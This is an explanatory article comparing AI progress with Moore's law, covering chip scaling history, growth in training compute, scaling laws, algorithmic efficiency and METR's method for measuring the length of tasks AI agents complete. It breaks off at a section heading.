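# Will AI capability keep doubling as Moore's law did, and when could AI take over whole tasks?

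## Moore's law, and what it takes for a trend to keep doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Since 2025 many people have compared progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with it, largely because of one chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. The chart shows that the length of task the best systems can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled every few months. A feature in The Indian Express sets that chart beside Moore's. If the doubling continues, it should be possible to calculate when a firm can hand over a task of a day, a week or a month and get finished work back. Whether that calculation can be trusted depends on how doubling trends behave and how often AI systems fail. Chips offer evidence about doubling trends, because engineers and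 economists have studied both the decades when the doubling held and how it weakened.

### Tasks, jobs and other terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a code editor or a browser, and can work through many steps towards a goal. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

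Reliability is the probability that a system completes a task of a given kind correctly on one attempt. Popular accounts often overlook it. The Indian Express describes METR's chart as showing tasks that agents complete "reliably", but the headline figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, a rate few people would call reliable.

A whole task is a piece of work done from instruction to usable result without a person stepping in. For example, a model does a whole task when it returns a contract ready for signature, but only helps with one when it drafts a clause for a lawyer to rewrite. Delegation means giving an AI system a whole task, whether or not someone checks the result, instead of using it as an assistant.

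A job involves more than a single task. A bookkeeper reconciles accounts, chases invoices and answers the auditor, and also has to notice which of these needs doing today. METR's tasks come from programming and AI research, and its chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace, as The Indian Express points out. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in products and workflows, and it measurably affects productivity or employment. A doubling trend in capability can at best date the first stage. As a historical example, they cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads through the cloud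 far faster than factories could replace their machinery.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

On an ordinary chart, such growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upwards, which makes it hard to read. Researchers therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on this scale, and a bend in the line means the doubling time has changed.

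If a quantity doubles once every D months, the time t that it needs to grow from a starting value to a target is

t = D × log2(target / start)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Suppose a system can finish one-hour tasks, the target is a 32-hour task, and the doubling time is six months. The target is 32 times as long, which is five doublings, so the wait is 30 months.

An error in the starting point shifts the wait by a fixed amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. If the system can really manage only half an hour, the wait lengthens by one doubling, to 36 months. If the doubling time is nine months instead of six, each of the five doublings takes longer and the wait becomes 45 months. The formula also holds only if D stays constant. The mathematics can't guarantee this, so any guarantee has to come from knowledge of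 what drives the growth.

### What Moore counted

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits (electronic circuits on a single piece of silicon). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that there is a number of components at which the cost per component is lowest. Adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each one, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however many there are. But every extra component is one more chance of a defect, so the yield (the share of circuits that work) drops, and past a certain point the cost per component rises again.

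Moore tracked that cheapest size, counting transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors as components. In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, he recalled that it was about ten components in 1962, and that yields collapsed beyond that. By 1965 it was 50. Moore estimated that the number was roughly doubling each year and saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components for 1975.

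Moore based his forecast on little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, describes a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Over that period, the count grew from a single transistor to 50 components, which is fewer than six doublings. Moore projected ten more.

The forecast came true, or near enough. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then asked where the growth had come from. By this time he was at Intel, the chip company that he had co-founded. He divided the increase since 1959 into three parts:

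| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings (arithmetic) | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 | No slowing in the near future |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of four |

Multiplied together, the factors give 64,000, close to the increase from sixteen yearly doublings. Cleverness had contributed the most, largely by covering the chip with working components instead of the wiring and insulation between them. The newest memory chips were already close to the maximum practical density, so Moore expected the rate to slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. By calculation from his factors, larger chips and finer lines together had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years, which is close to the rate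 he expected.

Popular accounts often blend the two forecasts. The feature in The Indian Express, for example, says that Moore predicted a doubling every year and that the law has held for more than 50 years. Doubling every year for 50 years would multiply the count by about a million billion, while doubling every two years would multiply it by about 34 million. Both would look like straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

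### Why the doubling lasted

For about three decades, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and reduced its power use. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained why for the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips. If every length and voltage in the device is divided by a factor κ, and the concentration of the impurity atoms that control how the silicon conducts is multiplied by κ, the electric field inside the device stays the same. Current, capacitance and switching time each fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². The circuit's area also falls by a factor of κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

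With a scaling factor of κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each switches about 1.4 times as fast, and the chip produces no more heat than before (calculated). Engineers call this relationship Dennard scaling. Dennard's team checked the theory with κ = 5 by building transistors with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The electrical curves of the two devices looked much alike once the team had rescaled the axes by five.

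In the 1980s and 1990s, the performance of individual processors rose about 10,000-fold without substantial increases in cost or power, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Old programs ran faster on the new chips, so customers could upgrade without rewriting their software. The resulting market brought economies of scale that made it hard for technically better but incompatible designs to compete.

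Planning also helped sustain the doubling. Moore first meant his forecast to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's entry on him. It became a guiding principle for the whole industry, and the museum's history calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan jointly sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which experts set out the technology that chipmaking would need up to about fifteen years ahead. A company that fell behind the roadmap could expect its rivals to be on schedule. Moore's law is therefore odd evidence about trends in general, because part of its regularity came from people working to keep to it.

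### How it weakened

The paper by Dennard and colleagues had already described the exception that later caused problems. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the voltage swing needed to suppress the leak does not shrink with the device. Cooling the chip would help, but designers of chips that run at room temperature had to accept this limit, so voltages could not keep falling.

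The National Research Council found that by 2004 it was becoming infeasible to keep shrinking circuits, lowering voltage and raising clock speed together. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Once the voltage stopped falling, a faster clock made the chip hotter, and a mass-market machine could remove only a few hundred watts of heat. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers had difficulty reducing the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. That account dates the end of this scaling to 2007, a little later than the Council does.

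Single-processor performance had grown about 100-fold per decade, doubling every 18 months, but the National Research Council put growth after 2004 at about twofold per decade, or one doubling every ten years (both doubling times are calculated from the growth per decade). The Council measured performance by clock rate, which leaves out some gains from better design, but it saw little opportunity left for those gains either. Meanwhile, the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work, and the Council expected this approach to reach a power limit within a few years too.

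So in 2011 Moore's law still held as a prediction about transistor counts, but as a prediction of faster processors it had been wrong for most of the eight years since 2003.

Money was a slower constraint. An industry rule of thumb is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and by 2015 a new one cost about $14 billion. Research became more expensive as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divided the research spending of some 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept doubling every two years, so each researcher in 2014 accounted for about one eighteenth as much growth as a researcher in 1971. The effort required to keep up the same pace doubled roughly every ten years.

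The exact factor depends on whose research spending is counted. Other industry-wide measures in the paper range from 8 to 26, and the 2020 version in the *American Economic Review* keeps the figure of 18. The economists assumed that chip density grew at a constant rate instead of measuring it each year, but a slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their result. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem: records of early research may be incomplete, which would exaggerate the rise, though they took care to include firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Even their lowest estimate shows that research effort increased greatly to sustain steady growth in chip density.

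### Three tests for a doubling trend

This history suggests looking for three things before extending any such trend: a unit that means the same at every level, a steady rate over many doublings, and a known mechanism that can continue.

Transistor counts use a consistent unit. A transistor is the same kind of thing on a chip with a thousand of them as on a chip with a billion, and anyone can check the count. But the count did not reliably measure a chip's value to a buyer, as the break of 2004 showed. With AI, the unit itself is a problem, because it is the length of a task in human working time. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks and going from one-month to two-month tasks are both doublings, but it is far from obvious that they require the same kind of improvement.

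Moore's first projection was right, but the short record behind it gave little assurance that the rate would last. He extended fewer than six doublings by ten more, and after those the pace halved to one doubling every two years. By Bloom and colleagues' reckoning, the two-year pace lasted from 1971 to 2014, which works out to about 21 doublings. A run that long is hard to put down to luck. Over five or six doublings, though, steady exponential growth can look almost identical to the early part of an S-shaped curve that will soon flatten.

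The mechanism matters most for a forecast because it is the only one of the three that bears directly on years without data. Moore showed how to use one in 1975, when he split the trend into its causes, asked how much more each could contribute, and predicted the slowdown before it appeared in the data. Similarly, anyone who knew from Dennard scaling that gains in processor speed depended on falling voltage could watch voltage for signs of a slowdown. A mechanism can also keep working while becoming more expensive, as happened with chips, and the trend then lasts only as long as somebody is willing to pay for it. In AI, the obvious candidate for the mechanism is the computing power that developers use to train their models, and the cost of training has also been rising.

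## Since 2012: the growth of computing power and what it buys

AI's first doubling trend was in computing power. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) tracked how many arithmetic operations it took to train well-known AI systems. This number is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

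OpenAI had to estimate these totals. For most systems, its researchers counted the operations in one pass through the model and multiplied by the number of passes. When a paper lacked those details, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of that speed. Both methods give about 5 × 10^17 operations for AlexNet, an image-recognition system that trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size barely affects a trend that spans a factor of 300,000.

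Better chips explained part of the growth. More of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once, and from companies being willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but thought spending could still rise a lot because the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

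### A slower trend with a longer record

OpenAI had fitted its line to 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from seven decades. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled roughly every six months. A group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and compute in this group doubled about every ten months.

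The choice of systems explains much of the disagreement with OpenAI. A trend line from ordinary models in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017 climbs very steeply because it crosses from the group of ordinary models to the group of larger ones. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, started from AlphaGo Zero and found almost no growth, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute. Sevilla's team treated the groups separately, though it chose which models belonged in the group of larger models partly by judgement. That group had only 16 models, so its slower growth may be noise.

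The most recent figure comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of charts that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year, which works out to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months.

| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth over five years (arithmetic) |
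|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 200,000x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 1,500x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 70x |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 3,100x |

Extending OpenAI's trend by five years would have given an estimate off by a factor of more than 60 if the true rate was Epoch's. The newer trend has a better record. Compute among the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is 13 doublings, compared with fewer than six when Moore made his first forecast. An operation also counts the same in a small run as in a large one. The trend therefore does fairly well on two of the three tests drawn from the history of chips, consistency of unit and length of record. But it measures what developers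 put into their models, and forecasting what AI can do also requires a measure of the results.

### What ten times more compute buys

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used in training. For a language model, the error is usually the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

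Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased, provided that the developer divided the compute well between a larger model and more text:

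L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. The formula is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Because the exponent is only 0.05, multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11% (arithmetic). Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

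With the paper's values, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day of compute (10^15 operations a second for a day), which means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 7%. With a thousand times as much compute, the loss is 1.88 and the probability is 15% (arithmetic). That is a real improvement, since there are some 50,000 tokens to choose from, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

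Later work has mostly found the same exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling laws and found a plain power law with an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all of them.

The same survey describes how OpenAI used such a law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and their prediction was accurate.

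### How Chinchilla corrected the recipe

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

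Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The team found by three different methods that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion.

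The team then tested this by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, being smaller, cost less to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Developers normally lower it on a schedule that ends with the training run. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all its models, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and so made extra text look less useful. Many of its models were also very small. The episode is a warning about extrapolation, because the earlier curves looked smooth over many orders of magnitude but still led to poor decisions about how to use a large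 budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope can change from one range to another.

### From loss to tasks

If compute grows 5x a year and the exponent is 0.05, the loss falls by about 7.7% a year. So even steady progress in loss has needed exponentially growing inputs. Moore's law described exponential growth in the product, whereas growth in training compute is growth in effort, much like the rising number of researchers that Bloom and colleagues found behind steady growth in chip density.

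The loss also does not directly measure which tasks a model can do. It is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, but one wrong token in a critical place can stop the program from working. A small fall in the average might therefore make no difference to a task, or it might remove the one mistake that kept the model from finishing. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but a manager who wants to know whether a model can prepare the monthly accounts has to test it on that task.

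The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, shows a similar contrast between inputs and results. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Training compute has continued to multiply over the same period. A steady rise could mean fast or slow progress, depending on how much capability a point represents, so the index cannot show whether capability itself grows exponentially.

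### Chips and money

Training compute can grow because chips improve or because developers spend more. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The gains have been uneven, with performance per dollar barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Meanwhile, the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year.

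Multiplying 3.5 for spending by 1.49 for better chips gives 5.2, close to the observed growth of 5x. By this calculation, spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and better chips account for the rest. The figures cover somewhat different years, so the match is only approximate, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

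The trend is more fragile than the doubling time alone suggests, because AI developers have to pay for most of the increase in computing power with larger budgets. If costs grew 3.5x a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $52 billion in five years ($100 million × 3.5⁵). Chipmakers could rely for three decades on transistors that became faster and cheaper as they shrank.

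### Doing more with the same compute

Developers also learn to get more from each operation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that requirement falls to a third, the same chips can do what used to take three times as many. One example of algorithmic progress is Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute.

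The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs at small scale and extrapolated the difference. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and another group of colleagues, tracked the price of running models that reach a given benchmark score. That price fell 5x to 10x a year. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and removed the effect of competition by looking only at openly available models.

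The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It tracks the least training compute any model had used so far to reach each capability score, and measures how fast that minimum fell. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later reviewed the evidence and gave his own best guess.

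| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Changes in model design, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | about 2.2x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for initial training | 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | about 3x |
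| Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training compute | Early 2026 | about 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Least training compute to reach a known score | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The lower ones leave out most of post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and reasons through problems. MIRI's figure includes post-training, but it also describes how fast others can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. For example, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Rapid catching up helps firms that want today's performance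 more cheaply, but it is weaker evidence of when the frontier will reach a new level.

Better data may explain much of the estimated efficiency gain from algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He notes that Scale AI and Surge AI each earned roughly $1 billion a year, mostly, he believes, by labelling data for the large laboratories. He thinks this spending may be growing 3x to 4x a year, but admits that he lacks the data to show it. If he is right, some of the efficiency gain depends on developers paying for better data.

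The statistics are also weak. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how a careless reading of sparse data could produce an estimated gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, times a year. Ho also concedes that his earlier work was flawed because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

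The most important disagreement for forecasts is about how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach's team found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the team accounted for a total gain of 6,930x between 2012 and 2023, including a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Without larger runs, developers would have gained only the remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year.

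That result rests on small experiments. The team trained no model with more than 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to 10^23, and did not test better data or post-training. If the result holds for current models, though, algorithmic progress would not keep AI improving at the same rate once growth in compute slows, because much of that progress would slow too.

### Reasoning models and compute at the time of use

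Since late 2024 developers have also put computing power into reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

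Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025. They noted that such improvements had come largely without larger training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 appears to be an example, since it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Scores on the ECI fit this pattern, with reasoning models advancing by 14 points a year and other models by only 6.

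These results weaken the link between training compute and capability, but they do not show that progress has become cheap. A reasoning model uses more compute for each answer, and its owner pays for that compute with every question, whereas the cost of training is spread over all the model's users. The experiments behind a new model also take compute. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So a chart of the largest training runs now covers only part of the compute used to develop and run AI, and the rest may be growing faster.

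Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and colleagues that attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI can finish, to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. Tadepalli himself allows for an algorithmic share of anywhere from 31% to 71%. Even at the top of that range, compute would account for more than a quarter of the growth.

### Supply in late 2026

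The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare sites. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and builders can complete one in about two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest, that growth works out to a doubling of the largest site's capacity about every 11 months, roughly half the pace at which training compute has grown.

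The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge of about 6x in 2023. Chips also need fast memory so that processors don't sit idle waiting for data. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data, has grown 4.1x a year, so memory has kept up overall so far.

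Spending is approaching the limits that OpenAI considered distant in 2018. Capital expenditure on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is about the figure OpenAI used for the whole world's annual hardware budget.

### Can the growth continue to 2030?

Epoch AI considers the growth in compute, power and spending "set to continue through 2030". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that if training compute grows 5x a year, the largest models of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as those of early 2026. Rising revenue has let OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expand faster than the total supply of AI chips. They can continue to do so because the leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI chips.

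Developers can expand training runs faster than the supply of new chips grows by using a larger share of that supply, but only for a limited time. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of the supply must double each year. At that rate, a developer that used 5% of the supply for one run would need all of it in a little over four years. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total chip production.

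Some of the past growth came from longer training runs, which also have a limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives one year as a rough maximum. A developer that trains for longer risks finishing with a model that a rival could by then train more cheaply on newer chips.

The hardest constraint is probably money. To increase the supply of computing power 2.5x a year while chips improve by 49% a year, buyers have to multiply their spending by about 1.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion, that comes to about $8 trillion a year after four years. To increase the supply 5x a year, they would have to spend more than $11 trillion a year after two years. These calculations assume that all capital expenditure goes on chips, and a new generation of chips could improve faster than the recent average. Even so, it is hard to believe that training compute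 will keep growing 5x a year until 2030.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown from 2027, and the gap between supply and demand makes that timing plausible. Even if training compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips does now, it would double every nine months. A training run in 2030 would then be about 40 times as large as one in 2026, instead of about 600 times (own calculation).

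How much this would delay AI's ability to do longer tasks depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on scale, which is disputed. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months and that compute accounts for 54% of its growth, as in the study that Tadepalli cites. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x, simple arithmetic gives a doubling time of about 5.2 months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and about seven months if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Over five doublings, enough to go from a one-day task to a task of more than a month, the two cases differ by about nine months.

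## March 2025: measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can finish

Unlike figures for training compute, benchmarks directly test what a model can do, but they are hard to combine into a long trend. Scores on a new benchmark often approach the maximum within a year or two, after which the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Researchers then write a harder benchmark with its own scale, and scores on the old test can't be converted to the new scale.

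In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale for models as far apart as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of March 2025. GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some benchmarks also distort the comparison with people. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excludes questions that the best models could answer when it was made, so it tests AI where it is weakest.

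The team, nearly all of it from METR, chose human working time as the common unit. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already proposed rating AI systems this way in 2023. He used "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that outperforms most experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts get a month for each task. Kwa's team made this kind of rating measurable.

METR also had a practical reason for measuring tasks by length. According to its announcement of the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do a remote assistant's work. METR's researchers thought that agents usually had the knowledge for each step but failed at stringing many steps together. If so, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for agents.

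### The tasks

The team used 170 tasks from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
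| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Predict the best size for a model from much smaller training runs |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The full benchmark has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses its public tasks. One of the harder tasks in the March 2025 selection was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which took a person eight hours.

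The RE-Bench example is a small version of the scaling-law research behind Chinchilla. The agent must find the best trade-off between model size and training steps for a run of 5 × 10^17 FLOP, about the compute that trained AlexNet, but may experiment only with runs that use a fiftieth of that compute.

METR created the SWAA tasks because the oldest models could do almost nothing on the other two sets. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on HCAST. METR wrote the SWAA questions without looking at how any model did on them, to avoid biasing the set towards one generation of models.

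### Timing people

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app that could time answers of a second or two. In total, the team used more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours.

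The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The team estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks because it had no human attempts to use for them. It set every RE-Bench task at eight hours because participants had eight hours to get the best score they could.

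Leaving out the failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. People failed more than half of their attempts at many of the longest tasks, and those who succeeded may have been unusually quick or lucky. Kwa's team left out the failures because many people had given up to move on to an easier task, which the pay scheme rewarded. When the team calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for the models, it was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task.

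### Running the models

The team tested 12 frontier models released from 2019 to 2025, giving each about eight attempts at every task. A language model only produces text, so the team connected the models to a scaffold, a program that runs a model's Python code and operating-system commands and returns the results. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with a scaffold, so the team gave it zero on all the longer tasks.

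Another program scored each attempt, and the team converted the score to a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, success meant matching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Token limits do not seem to have held the agents back much, since most models stopped improving well before reaching them. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google engineer would have been paid for the same work.

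### From success rates to a time horizon

For each agent, the team fitted this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family.

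The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. Suppose that an agent has these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |

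The agent's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. They are 2 to 1 at 30 minutes, so they are even at one hour. The 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, although the agent never attempted a one-hour task. The odds at 15 minutes are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of success, so the 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

To find the trend, the team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model:

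log2(h) = a + b × release date

The constant a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. If a second invented agent came out 14 months after the first and had a horizon of four hours, the horizon would have doubled twice, or once every seven months. A line can pass through both of these points exactly, but with 12 agents it passes as close as possible to all the points. The smaller the remaining distances, the more regular the trend.

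### Seven months per doubling

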